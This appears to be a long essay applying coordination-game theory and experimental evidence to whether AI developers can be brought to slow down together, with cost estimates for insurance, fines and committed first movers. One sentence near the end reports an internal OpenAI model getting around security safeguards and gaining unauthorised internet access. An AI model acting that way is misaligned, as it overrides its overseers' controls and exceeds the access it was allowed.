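Real players follow risk dominance only loosely. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2021), Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Players chose the efficient action more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. They also chose it more often when it had a larger basin of attraction, which is the range of beliefs about the other player for which it is the better choice. That range is 1 − p*, so the insurance in the example widens it from 29 to 57 per cent. On this evidence, the insurance should make pacing more likely but not certain, and a smaller measure may help even if it leaves p* above one half.

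The size of the payoff differences also matters. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three games with the same p* of 0.8 but different penalties for choosing the worse reply. When the penalty was larger, players switched to the better reply more readily, and the inefficient outcome took hold more often.

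This matters for the choice between insurance and a fine. As a developer goes from certainty that its rival will race to certainty that its rival will pace, the advantage of pacing over racing rises by 7 in the original example, by 3.5 with insurance of 3.5, and by 11.67 with a fine of 4.67 on a lone racer. Both measures give the same p*, but the fine should move developers faster toward whichever equilibrium they are already heading for, which is mutual racing if they start out pessimistic.

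Large groups do much worse than pairs. The classic demonstration is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), in which groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player's pay rose by 20 cents for each step in the group's lowest effort and fell by 10 cents for each step in the player's own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

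Harsanyi and Selten's full theory predicts an effort of 7 because it gives priority to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that is best for everyone. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) reports that 72 per cent of the players had dropped to an effort of 1 within ten rounds. Raising effort by a step is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will do the same. With 14 others deciding independently, a player has to be about 95 per cent sure that each of them will.

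The experimenters then removed the charge for effort, and by the fifth round 96 per cent of players chose 7. When they restored the charge, 84 per cent chose 1 within five rounds. The temporary subsidy had removed all the risk of high effort, but its effect did not last. But when players were in fixed pairs, with the charge still in place, 90 per cent reached 7 within seven rounds.

The leading AI developers are few and deal with one another repeatedly, so they are more like the fixed pairs. But if the most reckless developer determines the danger for everyone, they also share the feature that made the large groups fail.

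### Payments that end

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) is the most direct test of temporary incentives. Groups of four students played the employees of a firm for thirty rounds, choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 in each. Each player's bonus was the group's lowest effort multiplied by a bonus rate. At the opening rate of 6, a player who moved from 0 to 10 lost 50 units if anyone else stayed at 0 and gained 10 if everyone moved. Moving made sense only for a player who was at least 94 per cent sure that each of the others would move too. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 groups.

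The experimenters then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the groups. At 14, the confidence each player needs in each of the others drops to 71 per cent. (The working paper prints 76 per cent, but its payoffs give 71.) Ten rounds later, all four players were at maximum effort in 15 of the 38 stuck groups that received a raise, while 11 still had a lowest effort of 0. Groups that restarted at the old rate didn't improve.

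Raising the rate by more worked no better. All four players reached the maximum in 8 of the 14 stuck groups whose rate rose to 8 or 10, but in only 7 of the 24 whose rate rose to 14. The published version, Brandts and Cooper (2006), also concludes that large increases have no more impact than small ones.

Global-games reasoning doesn't explain this. If a player thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or all three of the others will move, the chance that all three will is 25 per cent. Even at a rate of 14, moving is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 36 per cent, so this reasoning predicts that none of the raises would work.

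Brandts and Cooper think the raise mattered mainly as a signal to increase effort together. Nearly every player increased effort as soon as the raise came, whatever its size, and groups in which more players made a large jump usually ended up at higher effort levels. If they are right, the raise served partly as a public announcement, so experiments in which players talk to one another are relevant too.

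The gains only partly lasted after the higher payments ended. Ten groups went from a rate of 14 back to 6, and eight of these had climbed above 0 by then. Two of the eight stayed at the maximum throughout. In the other six, at least one player cut effort immediately. The two of these groups that recovered were those in which the remaining players kept their effort steady, and the other four settled at a lower level. When the rate fell only to 10, average performance improved.

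### An experiment framed as an AI race

A recent experiment gives more reason to doubt that the size of a payoff change matters much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 units, worth £2, but a setback could wipe out the winner's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

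Both of the study's preregistered questions produced null results. Unsafe play was no less common when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and participants in the main sample chose it about 56 per cent of the time in both conditions. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict how often they played unsafe either.

The first null result is surprising because the theory predicts a large difference between the two conditions. If players had to play either safe or unsafe throughout, all-safe and all-unsafe play would both be equilibria at maximum risks between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, a range that includes the two conditions. The value of p* for safe play is 0.68 at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 0.03 at 90 per cent, so unsafe play is risk-dominant in the first condition and safe play is overwhelmingly so in the second.

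The players could also respond to each other's moves, which changes the equilibria. Always playing safe is then not an equilibrium in any of the three conditions, because a rival can take a half-step lead with one unsafe move and play safe from then on. But the equilibria in this version of the game also differ between conditions. They are unsafe at 60 per cent, while at 90 per cent the only one is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, which keeps both players safe.

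After seeing the early results, the researchers added a condition with a much lower risk, 10 per cent. Unsafe play there was 64 per cent, a modest but statistically significant increase.

The more quotable findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled after the rival had played unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, the same association was weaker and just missed significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. Among players whose last moves were both safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis included first-round choices (p = 0.048 with them, 0.113 without). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows cause and effect.

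In the experiment, unlike in an AI catastrophe, the setback hit only the player that had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. The experiment also compared fixed levels of risk, so no pair saw the risk change partway through. Brandts and Cooper's groups did see a change, which reached all members at once, and they responded more to the change itself than to its size. The two experiments suggest that a modest measure announced to all developers at once may do as much as an expensive one.

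### The price of real measures

The measures look different in dollars. Suppose a leading developer would lose $20 billion in business by pacing alone. The figure is invented, but its order of magnitude is reasonable for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. This loss is 5 units in the running example, so one unit is worth $4 billion.

A government procurement preference for developers that pace amounts to a payment to every pacer. Lowering p* from 0.71 to 0.43 takes 2 units, or $8 billion of extra profit a year for each developer. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, that means $40 billion of additional contracts a year for each. A preference worth $1 billion in profit would lower p* only to 0.68. As an incentive, then, a preference is either weak or expensive. It might still be useful as a public signal, and it costs little if the government would have bought similar systems anyway.

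Liability law costs the state little, but it is hard to make the expected penalty large enough. A developer pays for racing only if harm occurs and a court traces it to the developer. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a year, damages would have to be $160 billion to match a guaranteed fine of $8 billion. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a real catastrophe the courts may not be functioning. The finding that behaviour was the same at risks of 60 and 90 per cent is discouraging for liability too, since it also works by making the developer bear more of its own risk. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because developers would pay premiums every year instead of paying only after harm occurs.

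Access to computing power can serve as a reward or a penalty. Subsidising computing for pacers is expensive and gives them the means to go faster. Withholding new chips from racers works like a fine and requires no public spending when everyone paces. However, it depends on controlling the chip supply in every country with a serious developer, and it would be slow to affect companies that already have large stocks of chips.

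Loss insurance comes closest to being cheap. A promise of 3.5 units to each of two developers would be $14 billion apiece, and a developer could claim it only if it paced while the other raced. With five developers and payments scaled to the share of rivals that race, the largest possible bill is $21 billion a year. Private insurers would dislike the risk because a single racer triggers claims from all the pacers at once, so governments would probably have to make the promise.

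Insurance also suits companies better than states. If the payoff from pacing alone is −10 instead of 0, as Bessent's view of China implies, the promised payment has to rise from 3.5 units to 13.5, or $54 billion. Money may also be no compensation for a lost military advantage. Even between companies, the insurer would need inspections to establish who had paced and who had raced before paying anyone.

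## Random moves and the long run

In global games, developers end up at the risk-dominant choice because each one reasons about what the others know. Another body of theory makes the same prediction but assumes almost no reasoning. Players see what everyone else is doing, switch to the best reply, and occasionally move at random instead. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the approach in 1990. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Young, in a separate paper the same year, used it to choose between equilibria.

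Without random moves, a group in which everyone races or everyone paces stays that way for ever. With them, the group can get from any state to any other, and it eventually moves back and forth between all racing and all pacing. Theorists call these moves errors or mutations. For an AI developer, an error could come from a new chief executive's convictions, a misjudgement about a rival or a deliberate experiment. If errors are rare and independent, the group spends most of its time in the equilibrium that takes more of them to leave. As the error rate falls towards zero, the share of time spent there approaches 100 per cent, and the equilibrium is called stochastically stable.

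### Three errors one way, two the other

In the example with five developers, pacing is the better choice only for a developer with at least three pacing rivals. Suppose all five are racing and two of them start pacing by mistake. Everyone still does better by racing, so the two go back to racing. If three make the mistake, each remaining racer has three pacing rivals and will start pacing too if it is the next to reconsider. Leaving the equilibrium in which all five pace takes only two mistakes. If two developers start racing, each remaining pacer has only two pacing rivals and will race too if it is the next to reconsider.

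It therefore takes three errors to leave racing and two to leave pacing, which makes racing stochastically stable. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives a general formula for these counts, the number of rivals times the threshold belief, rounded up. Here 4 × 0.71 is 2.9, which rounds up to 3, and 4 × 0.29 is 1.1, which rounds up to 2. With the insurance of 3.5, pacing becomes a developer's better choice once two rivals pace, so the counts swap and pacing becomes the stable outcome.

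A difference of one error greatly affects how long a group stays stuck. Suppose one developer at a time, picked at random, reconsiders its choice and errs 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many times, on average, developers reconsider for each step out of a race.

| Step | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| From no pacers to one | 20 | 20 |
| From one to two | 120 | 120 |
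| From two to three | 1,553 | 82 |
| From three to four | 2,333 | 9 |
| Total | 4,026 | 231 |

The second error takes much longer to occur than the first because the first developer to err usually corrects itself before another errs. Once four developers are pacing, the fifth does best by pacing too. If each of the five developers reconsiders about once a quarter, there are about twenty revisions a year. At that rate, the race lasts about 200 years without the insurance and about 12 with it.

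The figures are reversed for pacing, which, once established, lasts an average of about 12 years without insurance and about 200 with it. The one-year payment in the first stag hunt example had a permanent effect only because the developers in it never made mistakes.

These numbers depend heavily on the error rate, which nobody has measured for AI developers. At 1 per cent, the race lasts about 21,600 years without insurance and 220 with it. At 10 per cent, it lasts 31 years without insurance and 4 with it. The theory's prediction is sharpest when errors are very rare, which is also when it takes longest to come true. The wait also grows quickly with the size of the group. With 101 developers and the same payoffs, leaving the race would take 72 errors. Weidenholzer repeats an example from Mailath and colleagues, the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that individuals switching independently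 are very unlikely to displace it in any reasonable time.

### When change comes sooner

The arrangement of players can shorten the wait. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) found that history largely determines play in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but that evolutionary forces can determine it when players deal with only a few neighbours. Suppose the developers form a ring and each is affected only by the one on either side. With the insurance in force, pacing is the better choice for any developer with at least one pacing neighbour. Two adjacent pacers therefore both keep pacing, and their neighbours join them, then the neighbours' neighbours. The wait for the first few errors doesn't depend on the size of the ring.

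Only the risk-dominant choice spreads this way. Without the insurance, that choice would be racing, and two adjacent racers would spread it around the ring just as reliably. The leading AI developers also don't form a ring. Each competes with all the others, and a serious accident at one would affect everyone.

Weidenholzer also describes models in which players can move or choose whom to deal with. In these models, the better equilibrium often wins because its players can avoid the others. Cautious developers could similarly share customers and research only with each other, but they couldn't escape the danger that racers create.

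Dividing a change into stages is more promising. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, found that a population changes faster when it can stop at stable halfway points. If a change needs three errors at once, the wait is roughly proportional to one over the cube of the error rate, or 8,000 at 5 per cent. With a stable halfway point after the first error, the longer stage needs only two at once, and the figure falls to 400. An agreement on outside evaluators could be a halfway point on the way to an agreement on speed, but it would save time only if developers would keep to it for its own sake.

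A moderate amount of noise can also be enough. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) studied populations in which each player responds to the whole population and makes an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff. They found that the wait to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players when noise is below a critical level, but stays bounded however many players there are when noise is above it. With an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, the wait is some 20 to 50 periods, or 5 to 12 years if players revise their choices once a quarter.

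*Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) shows that, on any network, a new practice spreads widely in fewer than 80 periods on average if the error rate is at least 5 per cent and the payoff gain is at least 150 per cent. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of bound to a broader class of networks, which is useful because outsiders seldom know exactly who influences whom.

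The payoff gain can be read as how much more a developer loses by being the only one to leave joint pacing than by being the only one to leave joint racing. With insurance of 3.5, these losses are 2 and 1.5, so the gain is 33 per cent. Insurance of 4.2 lowers the second loss to 0.8 and raises the gain to 150 per cent. An insurer that cares about speed should therefore promise somewhat more than the minimum that makes pacing risk-dominant, although a wait of 80 quarters is still 20 years.

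### Where the errors come from

Everything so far assumes that developers err as often when they are pacing together as when they are racing. Bergin and Lipman (1996) challenge this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If errors are experiments, they argue, "surely agents experiment less in states with high payoffs". Players in the best equilibrium have no reason to experiment, while players in a worse one may try something else in the hope of escaping it.

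They proved that this freedom leaves the theory unable to predict the long-run outcome. For any long-run outcome that is possible without errors, some set of small error rates keeps the group close to it nearly all the time. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players, where it takes 40 errors to leave the better equilibrium and 60 to leave the risk-dominant one. If the error rate is ε in the risk-dominant equilibrium but ε² in the better one, the 40 errors are as unlikely as 80 errors at rate ε, so the better equilibrium lasts longer.

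If error rates while racing and pacing differ only by a constant factor, the difference can't reverse the prediction in the limit of very rare errors, but it can with five developers and realistic rates. If the developers err 5 per cent of the time while racing and 1 per cent while pacing, joint pacing lasts about 230 years on average and joint racing about 200, even without insurance. A policy that makes companies more content with pacing, or more restless while racing, could therefore do as much as one that changes the threshold belief.

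Weidenholzer reports a second objection, from Kim and Wong. Adding an option that is worse than both others, whatever anyone else does, can reverse which equilibrium is selected. If one player choosing that option would hurt those in the risk-dominant equilibrium enough, a single error could make everyone leave it. Both objections are weaker in large populations where behavior spreads locally, but that doesn't apply to five developers who all affect one another.

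*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found that 96 per cent of laboratory subjects' decisions in networks were best replies to what others had just done. An error rate of 5 per cent is therefore about right for laboratory subjects, though the rate may be different for companies. Errors were less frequent when they cost the player more. They showed little sign of clustering in time or space, which supports the assumption that they are independent, but some individuals erred more than others.

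Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large population with two groups that preferred different equilibria. Their subjects also played mostly best replies, but the error rate depended on the payoff from the best reply, not the payoff from the error. The rate differed between the groups and declined over time.

The disagreement affects how much insurance helps. A developer that paces alone among racers gives up 5 without insurance and 1.5 with it. If people err more when they lose less by erring, as Mäs and Nax found, insurance both lowers the number of errors needed and makes each one more likely. On Lim and Neary's account, it doesn't make errors more likely, because racing among racers still yields 5 and insurance changes only the payoff from pacing. The decline in errors over time is discouraging on either account, because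 a group that has raced for years may make fewer errors than the early rounds suggest.

Attitudes to risk also change the counts. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) replaces average payoffs with a measure that includes the player's attitude to risk, which moves the threshold between the two equilibria. In the running example, pacing has the wider spread of payoffs, so a developer that dislikes uncertain profits would need to be more than 71 per cent sure that its rival would pace before doing so itself. Caution about profits can therefore discourage pacing even when caution about catastrophe favours it.

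### Five companies are not a population

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Wallace and Young, 2015) describes this theory as dealing with large populations of individuals who meet at random and follow simple rules, whereas traditional game theory deals with small numbers of rational players. The leading AI developers are closer to the traditional case, since they have strategy departments and their chief executives talk to one another.

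Deliberate players can move together without waiting for independent accidents. If an event such as a frightening incident had a 1 per cent chance each quarter of moving four developers at once, the average wait would be about 25 years, compared with 200 years for the chain of separate errors. Executives can also create such an event. The endorsements of Amodei's essay came within hours of one another and hardly look like independent errors, although endorsing an essay is much easier than slowing down. A company may also move first on purpose, expecting others to follow, which changes the calculation again.

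Copying is another departure from the model, and it makes matters worse for a small group. If one of five developers races by mistake, it earns 8 while each of the four pacers earns 7.5. Developers that copy the top earner would then all race and end up with 5 each, so a single error is enough to end joint pacing. Copying can't end a race, because even when four developers pace, the one remaining racer earns more than they do. The insurance helps, but it still takes four errors to leave racing, compared with two to leave pacing.

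Whether copying favours cooperation can depend on the number of players. Weidenholzer reports that copying favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium in some well-known models, including one by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which players meet in random pairs. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* shows that the same model favours the risk-dominant choice when the population is small enough, which means fewer than six players with the running example's payoffs. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* finds a similar reversal. With only three players, joint hunting takes three errors to establish and one to destroy, but it is the stable outcome in a sufficiently large population. Companies that judge a strategy by the latest revenue figures of whoever is ahead are in the case where copying works against cooperation.

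The theory also assumes that the group can always return to an equilibrium it has left. A catastrophe, or a lead that no rival can close, makes that impossible. Suppose racing carries a 2 per cent chance of ruin each year and pacing carries none. The chance that the group escapes the race before ruin is then about 20 per cent without the insurance and about 80 per cent with it. So how quickly the group escapes can matter more than which equilibrium would prevail over centuries.

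The time available may be even shorter. Over five years, the chance of leaving the race through errors alone is about 2 per cent without insurance and one in three with it. Insurance reverses the long-run prediction, but more often than not the developers would still race for the whole period that matters.

### Paying for the errors

An outside institution that can't wait for random errors to produce cooperation can pay to encourage it. The Anh Han, whose population model is the source of the "dilemma zone", has studied with Manh Hong Duong and others how to do this at the lowest cost. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) compares rewards with penalties, and *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022) combines the two. In *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional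 reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024), the institution rewards cooperators only while there are too few of them.

The running example shows why that last rule saves money. A developer loses 5 by pacing if no rivals pace, 3.25 if one does, and 1.5 if two do, but it gains if three do. Suppose a sponsor pays each pacer just enough to cover its loss, and one more developer joins each year.

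| Year | Pacers | Paying only the shortfall | Paying every pacer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 and after | 5 | 0 | 25 a year |

The first scheme costs 16 units in total, while the second achieves the same result for 75 over the first five years and 25 a year after that. The sponsor should spend early, on the developers that have already slowed down, and stop when the fourth developer can join at no cost.

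The saving depends on the game being a stag hunt. Much of Han and Duong's work concerns games like the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators are at a disadvantage however many there are. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the sponsor would owe the five developers 10 units a year indefinitely. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) extends the analysis to a wider set of games.

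Even in the stag hunt, the sponsor can't leave after the third year. If it did, joint pacing would break down after about 12 years on average at an error rate of 5 per cent. Keeping the insurance of 3.5 in place extends this to about 200 years, but the insurance is no longer free, because a developer that races by mistake triggers claims from the rest. Those claims average about 0.8 units a year, or roughly $3 billion at the earlier rate of $4 billion a unit. A permanent subsidy of 2 to every pacer would produce the same behaviour for about 9 units a year, or $36 billion.

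## A few developers moving first

Accidental slowdowns take so long to end a race because a developer that slows down by mistake soon speeds up again. A developer that has bound itself to pacing will keep to it, and its rivals can rely on that when deciding whether to slow down too. Players who stick to one choice whatever others do are called a committed minority. The critical mass is the smallest share of such players that makes the rest follow.

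### The smallest group that is enough

In the example with five developers, pacing becomes the better choice once three rivals pace, so three committed developers are enough. Once the other two have joined, all five earn 10. Until then the three earn 5 each, the same as when everyone raced, so they lose nothing by moving together. But each of the three could earn 6.5 by going back to racing while its two partners kept pacing, so an intention to pace isn't enough.

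Once three developers have committed, a fourth that expects the fifth to keep racing gains only a quarter of a point by joining if all three hold, and loses 1.5 points if one of them defects. It therefore joins only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that all three will hold. Once four have committed, the last developer gains 2 points by joining, and pacing is still its better choice if one of the four defects.

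The insurance of 3.5 reduces the number of developers needed to move first to two. That number could instead rise to four if the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Real developers differ in size, so it matters which ones commit. In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther (2010) call a group a tipping set if switching by its members leads everyone else to switch. One of their examples is airline security. An airline that screens its own bags is still exposed to unscreened bags transferred from other airlines, so it gains more from screening when the others screen too.

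Suppose the five developers have 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the influence on one another's payoffs, and each prefers to pace once the rivals already pacing hold at least 5/7 of its rivals' combined influence.

| Committed developers | What the others do |
|---|---|
| First and second (45, 25) | All three join at once |
| First and fourth (45, 10) | The second joins, then the third and fifth |
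| Second and third (25, 15) | The first joins, then the fourth and fifth |
| First and fifth (45, 5) | Nobody joins |
| Third, fourth and fifth (15, 10, 5) | Nobody joins |

When the developers were equal, any three moving first were enough to tip the rest toward cooperation. With developers of different sizes, some pairs are enough, but the three smallest don't bring anyone else along. The leader doesn't have to be among the first movers, because the second- and third-largest developers make up most of the competition it faces.

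A sponsor could also buy the commitments. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities*, analysed "divide and conquer" contracts, in which the sponsor puts the players in order and offers each one just enough that it would accept even if only those before it did. The first three of five equal developers would need the 5, 3.25 and 1.5 units worked out earlier, and the last two would join without payment. The total is 9.75, whereas paying all five as if each were pacing alone would cost 25.

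Unlike the insurance, these contracts don't depend on developers making the risk-dominant choice, because each developer does better by pacing, no matter what the developers after it in the order do. The contracts also treat identical companies unequally, so every company has a reason to hold out for the first contract. A sponsor that could see who was pacing might promise to cover only actual shortfalls, and in the example it would then pay nothing. That works only if the last two developers have stag hunt payoffs.

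### Committed minorities in the laboratory

The best-known figure for a critical mass, 25 per cent, comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), in which 194 people in ten online groups played a naming game. In each round, players met in pairs, saw a photograph of a face and earned money if they both typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities of less than about 25 per cent failed, and larger ones converted most or all of the group.

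A quarter of the group can change the name the group uses because no player sees the whole group. The confederates never switch back, and by chance some players meet several of them in a row and adopt the new name. The next players are then more likely to encounter it.

The naming game makes this easy because one name is as good as another, and a player only has to guess which one the next partner will use. In a large population where each player responds to what its last three partners did, a player choosing between two equally good options switches when two of the three used the new one. A committed minority of just over 11 per cent then eventually converts the whole population. With the running example's payoffs, a player would switch only after seeing all three partners pacing, because two out of three is below the threshold of 0.71. The committed share would then have to exceed 67 per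 cent.

AI developers also watch all their main rivals at once, so they are unlikely to mistake a lucky run of encounters for a trend. The 25 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of them would have to commit.

Simulations can have the same bias. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, report that estimates of the critical mass usually fall between 20 and 30 per cent. In their own model, committed agents move around a network while ordinary agents copy whatever most of their neighbours have recently done. In many configurations the committed minority always won if it had enough time, so the researchers measured how long winning took. Their ordinary agents, like Centola's players, lose nothing by switching.

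In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), participants chose between two options and paid a penalty when they failed to match the people they met. Their preferences gradually shifted towards the option that the group wasn't using, until everyone would have gained if the group had switched, but many groups never did. A threshold model, which compares the benefit of leaving the norm with the cost of not conforming, correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would switch.

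Groups stayed stuck even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Measures that gave participants a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups escape. The people who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity.

A cooperative group can also start small and grow. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) used a game where pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, the kind in which cooperation had collapsed in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. Weber started with pairs, which usually cooperate well, and slowly added members until there were twelve. Some of these groups kept effort well above the minimum, while groups that began with twelve members did not. Groups sustained this effort as they grew only when newcomers had seen the group's earlier record.

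For AI, this suggests starting with two developers and admitting others once they have seen the pair keep to its limits. But Weber's future members could not harm the pair because they were not yet playing, whereas developers outside a pacing agreement are racing against it. In the example, when two developers pace and three race, the two pacers earn 2.5 each and could earn 5.75 by racing. Adding members slowly seems better suited to measures that benefit participants even when outsiders ignore them, such as sharing information about security failures.

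### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other molecular biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, about the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. No law required the pause, but Berg later said that everyone observed it.

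The signatories were nearly a tipping set. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose laboratories had developed the technique, and few other laboratories could yet do the work. The group wrote on behalf of the US National Academy of Sciences and asked the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, to oversee the field. A scientist who carried on could expect disapproval from the colleagues who reviewed papers and grants.

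Holding back also required little sacrifice. The pause covered named experiments for about seven months, and anyone who broke it would have gained little more than publishing first. AI companies would be giving up revenue and perhaps a military advantage. The case shows that a small, prestigious group can stop a field without legal force when little is lost by waiting, but it is much weaker evidence about a race with a large prize.

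The pause's members also didn't know that the Soviet Union was working outside it. Although Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme in these years that adopted the new genetic techniques (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

### The campaign against footbinding

For centuries Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because other families wanted brides with small feet for their sons. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) recounts that the Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665. Most women in northern rural counties still had bound feet at the start of the twentieth century. The practice then disappeared within about 30 years.

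Gerry Mackie argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. A family that stopped alone would harm its daughter's marriage prospects, but a group of families could stop together. From the 1870s, reformers organised societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second pledge supplied husbands for daughters with unbound feet, so a society needed only enough members for their children to marry one another.

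AI developers lack that protection, since a company that paces its development still faces any catastrophe caused by one that races. The pledges were also mutual promises, which matter for AI agreements in their own right.

Economic change may explain some of the decline in footbinding. Bossen and Gates (2017) use interviews with elderly rural women to argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that binding kept girls sitting at textile work, which lost its value when factory cloth arrived. If so, families had less reason to bind feet whatever their neighbours did, and the societies account for less of the decline.

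Mackie applied the same theory to female genital cutting, where it has done badly. If families cut their daughters mainly because other families do, nearly everyone in a community should do it or nearly no one should. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in Sudan (*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, 2015). They found that cutting rates were spread across a wide range, and that families that cut lived alongside families that didn't. Persuading a few families to stop there wouldn't necessarily lead the rest to stop.

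*The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020), a later modelling paper, found that ordinary differences between people could sharply limit how far a change spread. In the modelling, programmes that recruited a representative sample spread change more reliably than those that recruited the people most willing to change. This matters for AI because the first companies to volunteer for pacing will usually be the most worried ones, and their example does little to persuade a company that sees less danger.

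### Which AI developers would be enough

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of capable ones in China. Commitments from two of the American companies might bring in the third if it has stag hunt payoffs and its choice depends mainly on the other two, with little influence from the Chinese companies. The second condition is harder to meet.

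Two American companies have recently slowed down. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that pre-training had been due to start in November. Anthropic wants other companies to slow down too.

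These delays are weaker than the commitments in the example. OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own. Anthropic's delay was voluntary, but a rival learns little from a six-week delay about whether Anthropic will still be pacing in a year, or would keep pacing if nobody followed.

The delay gives some evidence of how much moving first hurts a developer. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If investors don't punish caution, slowing down unilaterally may hurt companies less than they fear. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay that let a rival take the lead.

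Amodei describes how a first mover can also influence other developers through recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company. Companies that don't follow risk losing recruits, but this pressure probably does more to spread practices that are easy to copy than to bring about a long slowdown.

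After the September endorsements, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick (reported by Berkowitz). That doesn't follow, because in the example a developer that paces alone loses 5 and persuades nobody, so even one that sincerely wants joint pacing would decline. Declining to move as one of three firmly bound developers would be stronger evidence of insincerity.

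### Developers that stay out

Joint pacing can survive if one of the five equal developers never paces, because each of the other four still has three pacing rivals, which is just enough. If two never pace, the remaining three have only two pacing rivals each, and pacing breaks down. The insurance would keep those three pacing, but only at its maximum cost of $21 billion a year.

When developers are unequal, whether the others keep pacing depends on the size of the one that stays out. In the example with unequal influence, they keep pacing if any one of the three smallest stays out, but not if the second-largest does. A laggard that stays out may therefore be harmless at first but cause the agreement to fail later, as it catches up. The same logic underlies Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's.

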